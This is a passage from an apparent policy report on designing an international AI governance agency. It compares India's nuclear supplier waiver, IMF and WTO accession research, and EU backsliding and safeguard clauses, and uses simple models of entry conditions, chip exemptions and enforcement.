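Critics also feared that imported uranium would help India's weapons programme indirectly. India uses imported uranium in safeguarded reactors and its own in the rest, as Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022) describes. Imports therefore free Indian uranium for other uses. A tonne of natural uranium, irradiated briefly, yields roughly 0.9 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, so 100 tonnes could yield

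100 × 0.9 = 90 kilograms,

enough for 11 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Without imports, India could still have made this plutonium, but it would have had less fuel for electricity.

### What happened afterwards

India and its suppliers gained substantial trade. India imported about 18,843 tonnes of uranium under safeguards between 2008–09 and 2024–25, and its yearly electricity output from imported fuel rose more than tenfold after 2009–10, to 39 billion kilowatt-hours (Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*). Australia did not agree to start sales until July 2026, under a deal more than a decade old (World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026)). Australia had worried about India's nuclear laws, which India has since reformed, according to The Week's *What made Australia finally decide to sell uranium to India?* (2026).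 American companies have not completed a reactor in India since the waiver, partly because a 2010 law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

The number of inspected plants in India grew slowly. Hiroshima for Peace lists nine Indian power reactors under safeguards at the end of 2018. The IAEA's report for 2024 lists 11, plus three fuel plants and two stores, for a total of 16 plants, compared with ten for the five recognised nuclear powers combined. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, counts 24 operating reactors, with 14 under safeguards and eight outside, but does not account for the other two. The IAEA's reactor count may be lower because it treats some pairs of reactors as one plant. By either count, the waiver brought in more inspectors but did not open the eight reactors that India held back in 2006. One of the excluded breeders has started a chain reaction (Free Press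 Journal's *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'* (2026)).

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, but neither has Pakistan, which had no waiver to protect. Independent estimates put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in 2025, while Pakistan's grew from about 60 to 170 over the same period. These figures don't establish that the waiver sped up India's programme, but nothing in them suggests that the waiver slowed it.

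Pakistan wanted the same deal, but Bush refused in 2006. A network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sold bomb-making technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan now argues that its record on nuclear safety and security qualifies it for NSG membership. Since 2009 it has also blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs, partly on the grounds that the waiver lets India build a larger stock. India had promised Bush that it would work towards that treaty.

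China joined the NSG in 2004 and should then have stopped selling new reactors to Pakistan. It built two more at Chashma, which it said an older contract covered, and two much larger ones near Karachi. It began another at Chashma in 2024. It never asked for a waiver. China had supplied Pakistan since the early 1990s and might have continued anyway, but governments that had just exempted India were badly placed to object. The Chinese-built reactors are under safeguards, so Pakistan got a version of India's bargain without the group's consent.

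No state has left the NPT since the waiver, so the worst prediction has not come true. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, did so before the waiver.

### Israel, France and China

Israel proposed in 2007 that the NSG adopt general criteria for trade with states outside the NPT. The group did not adopt them, and Israel received no waiver. Israel has no power reactors, so suppliers had little to sell it, and it allows IAEA inspections at only one research reactor. Pakistan had a greater need for fuel and reactors, but its only powerful supporter was willing to sell to it without the group's permission.

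France and China also stayed out of the NPT when it opened in 1968, and joined only in 1992. Members could accept their weapons without making an exception, because both had tested before the treaty's 1967 cut-off date. The date favoured five countries, but no state could gain the same status by building a bomb later. Joining legally bound China not to spread nuclear weapons, though a Chinese company still sold parts for Pakistan's enrichment machines in the mid-1990s.

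India could not join the NPT in the same way unless the treaty was amended. NPT members still call on outsiders to join as non-nuclear-weapon states "without preconditions", according to a 2024 United Nations document. The United States therefore sought an exception for India in the NSG, where 45 governments could waive their own guideline.

### When members make an exception

An exception makes sense for a regime when the holdout's participation is worth more than applying the rule uniformly. In symbols, that means

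V > n × q × H.

An exception is worth making if the value of having the holdout partly inside exceeds the expected harm from other states' reactions. Suppose that value is 30, and 40 other states might react, each doing harm of 20 if it demands the same terms or stops complying. If the exception raises the chance that each state does so by 2 percentage points, the expected harm is 16 (40 × 0.02 × 20), and members should make the exception. At 5 points the expected harm is 40, and they should refuse.

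But governments also weigh their own interests. The United States wanted a large partner in Asia and a market for its companies, neither of which improved inspection. As the sponsor, it got much of the benefit, while the harm was spread across all members. Exceptions are therefore likely to be more common and looser than the formula would justify. A small state without a sponsor will usually have to accept the standard terms.

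The prospect of an exception can also encourage states to hold out. India's 34-year wait makes this look unattractive. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each year of delay, as in the earlier example of EU candidates, a reward of 100 after that long is worth less than 3 at the start. An AI agency would probably face demands for easier terms much sooner. A holdout that expected them in three years would value the same reward at 73.

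### Limiting the damage

General eligibility tests make it harder for members to favour a friend. In December 2016, Rafael Grossi, who had recently chaired the NSG, circulated a draft with nine commitments, such as separating civilian from military plants, for candidates outside the NPT. Under the draft, a newcomer would also agree not to block the next such candidate, which would have stopped India from vetoing Pakistan. Members did not adopt the draft. General tests can still be written to fit one country, so members should agree on them before they know who will apply.

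If India's waiver had been set to expire after five years, renewing it would have required consensus, so a single supplier could not have kept it in place indefinitely by blocking its repeal. India would probably have refused this term, because a power reactor needs fuel for decades. An expiry date would suit AI better, because data centre owners replace their chips far more often than that.

Members should also ask the holdout to do more than it already does, and require some of this before it receives anything. The consequences of a serious breach should be automatic. India's nuclear suppliers relied on its statement about testing, and they still disagree about what that statement commits them to do.

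### A state with closed military data centres

Suppose that a state has a million AI chips, 50,000 of them at military sites that it refuses to open. It offers to let an AI agency inspect the rest. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the closed chips could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in

10^24 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 50,000 seconds,

or about 14 hours. A copy of India's deal would let the state do the most dangerous work out of sight. It would also let new chips for civilian data centres free older ones for the army.

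The exemption should therefore free military sites from inspection but not from the training limit. The agency could cap the number of exempt chips, forbid transfers from civilian sites and compare the total with factory and import records. It should apply a written definition of a military site, so that a cloud company could not avoid inspection by moving onto an army base. Inspectors might also visit a new building before the army installed anything secret, to check how many chips it could hold.

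These checks would leave a large gap. An electricity meter at the fence could show that the chips were drawing about 70 megawatts, but not whether they were training a new model or running an old one. Members could close most of the gap by setting the ceiling at a few hundred chips, but a major military power would almost certainly reject that limit. With a higher ceiling, members would have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to learn what happened inside.

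The United States and China would probably both want such an exemption, so the agency should offer it to every member on the same criteria. It could last three years, require a two-thirds vote to renew, and lapse at once if the exempt state moved chips into closed sites or broke the training limit. In return, the state could report serious incidents at military sites and give the agency the results of safety tests on its civilian models.

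If a state refused even a ceiling, members could still inspect its civilian data centres and sell it chips for use there, but they should not give it a vote on the training limit. India has traded with nuclear suppliers on similar terms since 2008, without a vote on their rules.

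## Do strict conditions change states, or only select those that already comply?

Members of a treaty usually keep its rules, but this is weak evidence that the treaty changed their behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responding to scholars who had concluded from high compliance and rare punishment that treaties hardly need enforcement. They compared these scholars to a school-board member who hears equally few mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra that rehearses less chose easier music.

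States can keep their compliance high by writing a treaty that requires little, or by staying out of a demanding one unless they already do most of what it requires. Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's *depth* by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many arms agreements were shallow by this measure. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The treaties at the end of the Cold War cut far more weapons, but the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody knows how many it would have kept without them.

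Members also have more to gain by cheating on deep treaties. In a numerical example by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. They can sustain a 5 per cent cut if each answers cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

A government may also reform to qualify for membership, and then do nothing new after it joins. Those reforms still count as a constraining effect, unless the government would have made them anyway.

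### A model with thirty states

Suppose that 30 states are considering joining an agency. Full compliance with its conditions would cost ten of them 2 each, another ten 8 each and the last ten 20 each, depending on how far each state is from complying now. As in the external-incentives model of EU accession, a state joins if the benefit exceeds the cost. States that join then keep their promises. The total cost to members measures how much the agency has changed their behaviour.

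If membership is worth 11, the first two groups join on full conditions, and the total change is

10 × 2 + 10 × 8 = 100.

If the agency halves its conditions, the costs fall to 1, 4 and 10. All 30 states join, and the total is

10 × 1 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 10 = 150.

| Benefit of membership | Conditions | States that join | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | Half | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | Full | 20 | 100 |
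| 11 | Half | 30 | 150 |
| 21 | Full | 30 | 300 |
| 21 | Half | 30 | 150 |

Easier terms increase total change only if they bring in more states. At a benefit of 11, they bring in the ten states furthest from compliance, which then account for 100 of the total change of 150. At a benefit of 3, ten states join on either set of terms, and they change half as much on the easier one. For every state to join at that benefit, the agency would have to cut its conditions to about 14 per cent of the full set, and the total change would be 42. At a benefit of 21, easier terms halve the total change.

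Selection effects can also mislead researchers. In the model, with a benefit of 3 and full conditions, the ten members comply perfectly, while the 20 outsiders fall short by 14 on average. Each member changed by only 2, and the other 12 reflects differences that existed before anyone joined. Someone who compared the two groups might credit the agency with the whole gap.

The agency could do better by setting different terms for different states. With a benefit of 11, it could ask the first two groups for full compliance and the third for half, for a total of 200. The WTO does something a little like this when it bargains with individual candidates. But every state would then have a reason to exaggerate its difficulties, and those that had complied fully might object, as critics of India's nuclear waiver did.

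The benefit might also grow as more states join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that members have to pay to monitor outsiders, which costs each member most when the group is small, and that companies outside the group can undercut those that pay to comply. Suppose membership is worth 3 at first, 9 once 10 states have joined and 21 once 20 have. Full conditions would then bring in all 30 states in three steps. An agency that started with easy terms would grow faster, but it would later have to persuade its members to accept stricter ones.

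### Cheats and outsiders

The model assumes that members keep their promises. Suppose instead that a cheat bears no cost and merely loses the benefit if the agency catches it. With a benefit of 11, a state in the middle group gains 3 from honest membership. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worth 11 × (1 − *p*), so the state will cheat unless

*p* > 8 ÷ 11 ≈ 73 per cent.

A state in the third group would never join on full terms and comply, but it would always join and cheat, since any chance of keeping the benefit is better than staying out. Strict written conditions alone would therefore screen out no states. The agency would have to check compliance before admitting a state, or punish cheating with more than the loss of membership.

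Adding up the change also assumes that all of it is equally useful. If only the third group has the chips to build a dangerous system, full conditions at a benefit of 11 produce 100 units of change but leave out every state that could build one. The MIRI team argues that one reckless project in a non-member state could cancel out the restraint of all the members. Half conditions might not help either, if a state that met them could still carry out the dangerous training run.

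The agency would then need to offer a larger benefit, which in this model is the difference between being a member and being outside. Members can widen that difference by penalizing non-members. The MIRI team suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members, in addition to the chip controls and sanctions in its draft agreement. But penalizing the United States or China in these ways would be expensive for the countries that did it.

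States also want membership for several reasons that are hard to combine into a single measure. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, a book chapter on the research, groups the explanations under national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. An agency that offered only chips would be appealing to just one of these, the benefits that depend on the treaty.

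### Evidence from the International Monetary Fund

Researchers have debated selection most closely in the case of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members choose when to accept one of its main rules. Governments that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign loans. New members can keep their existing restrictions for as long as they like, but they cannot withdraw the promise once they make it.

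Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. In the yearly records, governments that had promised not to restrict payments did so about 26 per cent of the time, and the others about 76 per cent. Stronger economies could explain much of that gap, so Simmons controlled for growth, reserves, the balance of payments, swings in export and import prices, borrowing from the IMF and the time since a country's last restrictions. With these controls, a country that had not made the promise had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 per cent for a similar country that had.

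The effect was largest, at about 27 points, two years after a country had lifted its restrictions. It had almost vanished by the sixth year. Simmons attributed the effect to reputation. The IMF seldom punished anyone, but a government that broke a public promise could frighten off foreign investors and traders. She also found that governments followed their neighbours. When the share of countries in a region that had accepted Article VIII rose by ten percentage points, the others' rate of acceptance rose by about 31 per cent. This supports the idea that membership becomes more attractive as it spreads.

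Researchers can control statistically only for traits that somebody has measured. Two countries might have the same growth, reserves and trade, but one has a finance minister who believes in open markets, so it lifts its restrictions and also accepts Article VIII. Without a measure of the minister's beliefs, researchers will wrongly attribute the lifted restrictions to the promise. This problem is called *selection on unobserved traits*. Simmons analysed what led governments to accept Article VIII, but she acknowledged in a note that her estimate of the promise's effect did not correct for this self-selection.

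Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data to deal with this problem. The IMF usually encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before acceptance. In those years they already behaved much like countries that had accepted. Even long before accepting, they had restricted payments less than countries that never accepted.

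Von Stein modeled the decisions to accept Article VIII and to restrict payments together, then looked at what the measured traits could not explain. If governments that accepted when their circumstances made it unlikely also restricted payments less than their circumstances predicted, an unmeasured trait such as political will probably lay behind both decisions. She found this pattern clearly among countries that had accepted, with a correlation of −0.53 between the unexplained parts of the two decisions. Among the others, it was weaker and could have been due to chance.

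After she allowed for this, the promise reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing later. Depending on the year, she attributed 31 to 95 per cent of the effect found in the ordinary analysis to selection. In her view, Article VIII mainly screened out governments that did not intend to comply, because they found it too burdensome to qualify.

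### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. A government that plans to comply may be tempted to break its promise in a crisis, and having made the promise may hold it back. They also argued that the reforms a government makes to prepare for a commitment are part of the commitment's effect.

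Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein had included a variable marking every year after a country accepted Article VIII. That variable by itself predicted acceptance almost perfectly, so her method could not produce reliable estimates. She had also changed how the analysis handled time. When Simmons and Hopkins kept her other choices but removed the correction for selection, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 to 14 points. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore did not come from selection.

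Simmons and Hopkins then used *matching*, which pairs each country that made the promise with a similar one that did not. They looked at six-year periods in which the promise came in the fifth year, and paired countries that had restricted payments equally often in the first four. They also tried to measure political will by whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital, belonged to the world trade system and was democratic. The promise reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

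This is better evidence of a constraining effect, but it is not conclusive. The interval is wide, and about a third of the 66 countries that accepted had no good match. Those countries may have been the most willing, in which case the result applies to the more hesitant ones. Matching also cannot control for unmeasured traits. For example, two countries with identical records can have finance ministers with different plans. Simmons and Hopkins recommended studying the matched pairs closely to look for such differences.

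Neither side rules out that entry conditions may change states before they join, which matters a great deal to an agency that sets such conditions. The IMF generally did not let a country accept Article VIII while it still restricted payments, and countries restricted payments less in the year of acceptance than at any other time. Some governments probably lifted their restrictions to meet that requirement. If so, the condition changed their behaviour even if the legal promise added little afterwards, and a study that only measures behaviour after acceptance would miss the change.

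### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Secrecy makes this question harder to answer for nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three types of government that might join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first never wanted nuclear weapons. The second wanted them but joined under pressure or in exchange for civilian technology. The third joined willingly, but its later leaders wanted weapons and found it dangerous to leave. The treaty constrains only the second and third types, but all three have reason to say they never wanted weapons.

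Researchers disagree about the NPT's effect. CSIS cites a review of 13 statistical studies. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. So few countries have built nuclear weapons that a changed date or a newly discovered programme can alter the findings.

The review comes from Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which also contains the most careful estimate of the NPT's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu used each country's characteristics to calculate how likely it was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with similar non-members, year by year. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and nearly six times as high, at 6.65 per cent, for non-members.

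Fuhrmann and Lupu's method has the same weakness as matching in the IMF case, since a government that secretly wants a bomb will hide the evidence. They tested for this and found that only a very strong hidden trait would reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably reduced proliferation, though it is less certain that it did so by as much as they estimated. The causes are hard to separate, as in the case of South Africa, which disarmed before it joined and had both security and membership reasons for disarming.

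### Rigorous entry to the World Trade Organization

Trade researchers can compare strict and easy entry within a single system. Many former colonies joined the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, with almost no negotiation, while other countries had to change their laws and tariffs first. *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (Allee and Scalera, 2012) found that trade grew more in countries that had gone through a rigorous accession than in those that had entered automatically. *The Value of Making Commitments Externally* (Tang and Wei, 2009) found that joining raised incomes only in countries that had faced rigorous entry procedures, and that the commitments helped most where government was weak.

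This comparison has one advantage over the IMF studies: former colonies qualified for the easy route because of their history, so the lack of demands on them doesn't suggest that their governments disliked reform. But former colonies were often poor and newly independent, and might have traded less whatever the terms of entry. Selection also affects the strict route, because only determined governments finish it. Uzbekistan, for example, is still negotiating, so it can't be counted among the countries whose trade grew after a rigorous accession.

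Tang and Wei took account of possible selection, and their result for weakly governed countries is hard to explain by selection alone. If strict entry only picked out good reformers, the commitments themselves should have made little difference. More plausibly, outside commitments made up for something these countries lacked at home. However, trade and income measure the results of reform, so they cannot show whether a government kept each of its promises.

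### What carries over to an AI agency

The WTO findings are encouraging for strict conditions, but the WTO offers new members a large reward, as in the case where membership is worth 21. An AI agency might be able to offer that much to a country that needs chips or expert help, and would then have good reason to insist on real reforms before entry. For a country with its own chips and laboratories, the reward might be closer to 3. Political ties would also influence who joined, as they do in trade and security organisations, so an agency should not treat the entry of many friendly governments as proof that its conditions work.

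Simmons describes how markets hold governments to their promises through reputation, but an AI agency could not count on the same effect. Importers and lenders notice when a government blocks payments, and they lose money at once. They might not notice a secret training run, and some investors would profit from it.

The NPT is a closer analogy for AI because states have strong security reasons to cheat and to hide it. But its members also accepted inspections, faced controls on nuclear exports and, in some cases, had the protection of a nuclear ally, so the difference that Fuhrmann and Lupu found can't be attributed to signing alone. It gives no reason to expect a similar difference from an AI agency that collected signatures but had no inspectors.

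None of these studies can predict what the United States or China would do, because they estimate averages across many countries, in which a small island can count as much as a great power. An agency might look very successful in such an analysis if it changed the conduct of 100 states that have few chips, even if the two largest AI powers had changed nothing.

An AI agency could collect better evidence on whether its conditions change states. Before publishing the conditions, it could record each country's laws, declared chips and known training runs. Later reforms would then be easier to date, although some governments would guess the conditions in advance. If the agency could examine only ten of 30 candidates a year, it could also draw lots for the order, but governments would probably accept this more readily for small states than for themselves. The first ten and the 20 still waiting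 would differ only by chance, so a difference in their conduct a year after the first ten entered would be good evidence of membership's effect. Comparing all 30 with their earlier records would help show how the prospect of membership had changed them, though other events could also have influenced them.

### When selection is useful

If membership gives a state access to sensitive technology, an agency may want its conditions to select. Suppose that 30 states apply, and that ten of them would pass restricted chips or model weights to others. Each honest member is worth 5 to the group and each dishonest one does harm of 20. If everyone gets in, the result is

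20 × 5 − 10 × 20 = −100.

Now suppose that 90 per cent of the honest states can meet a strict condition, but only 20 per cent of the dishonest ones can. The group admits 18 honest states and two dishonest ones, and the result is

18 × 5 − 2 × 20 = 50.

The entry condition has not reformed any state, but it has turned a harmful arrangement into a useful one. It has also kept out two honest states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement have similar reasons for asking states to have working export controls before they join.

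A condition can separate honest states from dishonest ones only if it is harder for the dishonest ones to meet. Copying a model law is about equally easy for both, as the Republic of Congo's diamond rules showed. Letting inspectors trace a sample of imported chips takes an honest government some staff time, but it could expose a government that has resold them. A large application fee would be a poor screen because it would keep out honest poor countries and admit dishonest rich ones.

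Screening is less useful for deciding which states to inspect. In the example, the condition keeps out eight of the ten dishonest states, and inspectors would have the most to learn in those eight.

Entry conditions test only the government that applies. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the Shah, nine years before a revolution brought his opponents to power. If this happened in a state that had joined an AI agency, the other members could not take back a copy of a powerful model they had given it at entry, but they could at least stop the next delivery of chips if they supplied them in yearly batches.

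## What keeps a member compliant once it is inside?

Once a state has joined, the other members can no longer use the promise of admission to influence it. Its government can repeal the laws it passed to qualify. It can also leave them in place but cut the regulator's budget, appoint a loyalist to run it, or keep inspectors waiting months for visas. Weakening or reversing compliance after joining is called *backsliding*.

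Expulsion is rare. The EU's treaties let a member leave but give the other members no way to expel it. The UN Charter allows expulsion, but the UN has never used it. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Russian government lost little that it still valued, but people in Russia were no longer protected by the European Court of Human Rights against later abuses.

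### The first years after entry

Levitz and Pop-Eleches, in *Why No Backsliding?* (2010), studied the post-communist countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007. They found that reform slowed after entry, but found little decline in the quality of democracy or government. They suggested that the new members still depended on EU money and trade, and that many of their citizens had come to value travelling and working in the West.

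The study could cover only a few years. Hungary changed course in 2010, six years after it joined, and Poland in 2015, eleven years after. Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in Hungary to write a new constitution, fill the media regulator with its own appointees and force many older judges to retire. In Poland, the Law and Justice party kept three properly elected judges off the Constitutional Tribunal. It then gave parliament control over the body that nominates judges and created a chamber to discipline them. Both countries had been in the first group of post-communist states to start membership talks.

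### Sixteen years of reports on Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 with known weaknesses, so the EU monitored them under a special scheme, the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. The Commission reported regularly on both countries' courts and fight against corruption, and on Bulgaria's fight against organised crime. It closed the scheme in September 2023.

The reports carried no automatic penalty. For three years after entry, the Commission could have let other members stop recognising the two countries' court decisions, but it never did. Instead, in 2008 it blocked about €500 million in funding for Bulgaria over fraud and poor management, and Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million of it. Some governments also cited the reports when they kept both countries out of the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. Both countries became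 full members of Schengen in January 2025.

Romania's prosecutors won convictions against several former ministers in these years, including a former prime minister. But in 2017 a new government issued a decree to decriminalise some abuses of office, then withdrew it after the largest protests since 1989. The Commission had also criticised the plan, but the protests probably did more to bring about the withdrawal.

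Between 2012 and 2024, Hungary's score on Transparency International's corruption index, where 100 is best, fell from 55 to 41. Bulgaria's rose from 41 to 43 and Romania's from 44 to 46. EU monitoring may have helped prevent a decline in Bulgaria and Romania, though their scores were also lower to begin with. The EU monitored the newcomers it doubted but trusted others, such as Hungary, that later backslid, which suggests that entry reviews can miss future backsliding.

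### Votes and money

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets members suspend a country's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of EU values, but only after all the other leaders agree that the breach exists. The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other, and while those governments were in power, members never voted even on the milder finding that there was a clear risk of a breach. The Commission ended Poland's case in May 2024, after a change of government.

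The EU's Court of Justice had more success when it gave precise orders. In October 2018 it told Poland to stop forcing Supreme Court judges into early retirement, and Poland reinstated them within about two months. Poland defied a later order to suspend the disciplinary chamber, so from late 2021 the Court fined it €1 million a day, an amount it later halved. The Commission deducted the fines, more than €500 million in all, from Poland's EU payments.

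A regulation adopted in December 2020 lets the EU withhold funds from a member whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. The other members can approve this by qualified majority if they represent enough of the EU's population, so a single ally of that member can't block it. In December 2022 they suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary. That was 55 per cent of the commitments in three regional programmes, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026).

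Under separate rules, the Commission held back most of the rest of Hungary's regional funds and required reforms in both countries before they could receive money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. It released about €10.2 billion to Hungary in December 2023, after a law strengthened the council that represents judges. But it did so the day before EU leaders were to decide whether to open talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to block. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release.

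### What the frozen money achieved

Both governments changed particular laws to get paid. Hungary set up an anti-corruption authority and strengthened the judges' council. Poland replaced its disciplinary chamber in 2022. Neither gave up political control of the institutions that mattered most to it. Larger changes began only after voters removed the two governments, in Poland in October 2023 and in Hungary in April 2026.

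In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, largely because of the new government's plans. Many of those plans are still not law, because two successive presidents allied with the former ruling party have obstructed bills on the courts. The EU therefore gave up much of its leverage over Poland before the reforms were complete.

Hungary had to do more before its funds were released. Péter Magyar's government made recovering them a priority, and the Commission judged that it had dealt with failings in public procurement, conflicts of interest and prosecution. Members lifted the 2022 measures in October, freeing €4.2 billion (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). The other €2.1 billion or so had expired because Hungary had not met the conditions in time. After visiting Budapest with other members of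 the European Parliament, Freund wrote that the reforms largely met the conditions but that their effect in practice remained to be seen (*Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, 2026). The Commission was then still reviewing more than €10 billion from the recovery fund.

Payments that the EU could stop did more to keep members compliant than past admission, which left the EU nothing to withhold, or Article 7. They led to specific laws and gave the opposition something to promise voters. But they did not make a determined government give up power, and the EU started late. Orbán had been in office for 12 years before members suspended any money under the regulation.

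### The next accession treaty

Earlier accession treaties had safeguard clauses too. European Western Balkans' *New safeguard mechanisms* (2026) describes the three in Croatia's treaty, which covered the economy, the internal market, and justice and home affairs. If Croatia fell short in one of these fields, the EU could suspend related rights. According to CeSPI, an Italian research institute, such clauses applied for only three years after entry. For the countries that joined in 2004, they had lapsed by 2007, well before Orbán returned to office.

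The Commission's October plan would let the EU suspend a new member's votes or freeze its funds for a serious breach of EU values or of the duty to cooperate sincerely. The plan originally set a 15-year probation (Euronews' *New EU members face 15-year probation period after joining the bloc* (2026)). By 19 November, ambassadors had broadly backed ten years as a basis for Montenegro's treaty (Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026)). A ten-year clause in the 2004 treaty would have covered Orbán's first four years but expired a year before Law and Justice took office in Poland. A 15-year clause would have covered the start of both governments.

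The Commission also wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins, though some members doubt that this would add much (Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026)). In a paper circulated in June, member states went further and wanted newcomers to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office before entering the EU (European Western Balkans' *EU members propose improved accession treaties to uphold support for enlargement* (2026)). The office investigates fraud against the EU budget, so joining it would make it harder for a later government to shield its friends from investigation.

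*Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026), from the Belgrade think tank CEP, argues that safeguard clauses would let the EU admit countries without undue delay and still keep them in check. That would work only if members were willing to use the clauses. The EU has had the power to suspend a member's voting rights since 1999 and has never done so.

### Which AI benefits members can take back

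An AI agency might not have a budget comparable to the EU's, so its leverage over members would depend on the technology they receive through it. The agency could easily withdraw some of that technology, but other technology would be impossible to take back.

| Benefit | What suppliers can do after a breach | What the member keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing time and online models | Close the account the same day | Results it has already saved |
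| Software updates and repairs | Stop them | The old version, which becomes less useful |
| New chips | Cancel the next delivery | Every chip already installed |
| Incident warnings | Stop sending them | Everything in earlier warnings |
| Model weights | Refuse newer versions | A working copy that it can duplicate |
| Training for engineers | Cancel future courses | The knowledge |

If one member rents 100,000 chips abroad and another owns 100,000 and replaces a fifth of them each year, a year's suspension would leave the first with none and the second with 80,000. The second would take two and a half years to lose half its capacity, and smuggling could slow the decline.

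Delivering chips in yearly batches would help, but it would not prevent a dangerous training run. Suppose a state is due 100,000 chips over five years and breaks the rules after two deliveries. Its 40,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 17 hours. The agency would therefore need inspectors at the data centre from the first delivery. The threat to stop deliveries is better suited to slower kinds of backsliding, such as leaving a regulator understaffed, and it would work only as long as the state wanted more chips.

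The agency should rent computing time to a member before letting it buy chips in large numbers. Until the member has a long record of compliance, the agency should withhold anything it can't take back. Even then, online access to a model would be safer than a copy of its weights and would give the member most of the practical benefit.

Members will want protection in return, and so would states that give up frontier development for a promise of access. Suppliers should bind themselves to continue service unless the agency finds a breach, and to restore it by a fixed date once the member corrects the problem.

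### Yearly renewal and automatic suspension

The Global Partnership on AI already requires members to "meet and sustain" its entry conditions. An AI agency could help enforce a similar duty by issuing certificates that last one year. To renew, a member would update its compute declaration, show that its regulator still had the staff and powers it had at entry, and let inspectors visit a site they choose. A member that failed to renew would lose access to new chips, whereas the WTO's yearly review of China carried no penalty.

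The delay before a penalty matters as much as its size. Suppose that a government with four years in office gains 10 a year by breaking a rule, or 40 in all, and that members can withhold benefits worth 15 a year. If they act after one year, the government loses

15 × 3 = 45,

so it is better off complying. If they act after two years, it loses only 30 and breaks the rule.

Automatic suspension would shorten the delay and prevent allies from protecting each other by doing nothing. Article 19 of the UN Charter automatically suspends a member's vote in the General Assembly when it owes two years' contributions, unless the Assembly accepts that the member could not pay. The United States owed the UN a large sum by 1999 and paid enough that December to keep its vote. The rule works because anyone can check how much a member owes.

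For AI, the triggers should be similarly plain, such as a declaration more than 30 days late or a refusal to admit inspectors. Inspectors would have to use judgement to decide whether a government has undermined its regulator, so they should publish their reasons and hear the member's reply. Their finding could then take effect unless two thirds of members voted to overturn it. Inspectors could still make mistakes. If they wrongly failed 2 per cent of 150 honest members each year, three would lose benefits they deserved. A 60-day period to correct errors would catch some of these cases, and the agency could begin with a partial penalty, like the one American officials imposed on Mexican airlines.

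Suspension should stop a member's benefits and votes but leave all its duties in place. A member that had lost its chip deliveries would still have to file declarations and accept inspections. It might refuse in protest, so the agency should offer to restore deliveries as soon as inspectors could return.

### Second-class members

Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, objects that the EU's planned clauses amount to a version of Article 7 for new members, with a broader scope and lower thresholds. He argues that they violate the equality of member states and the equality of citizens that underlies it. A Montenegrin government might lose its vote for undermining its courts, while a Hungarian one could do the same and keep its vote. The candidate countries also have no part in writing the clauses, which adds to the grievance (Euronews, *EU candidates will not have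 a say on anti-Orbán safeguards*, 2026).

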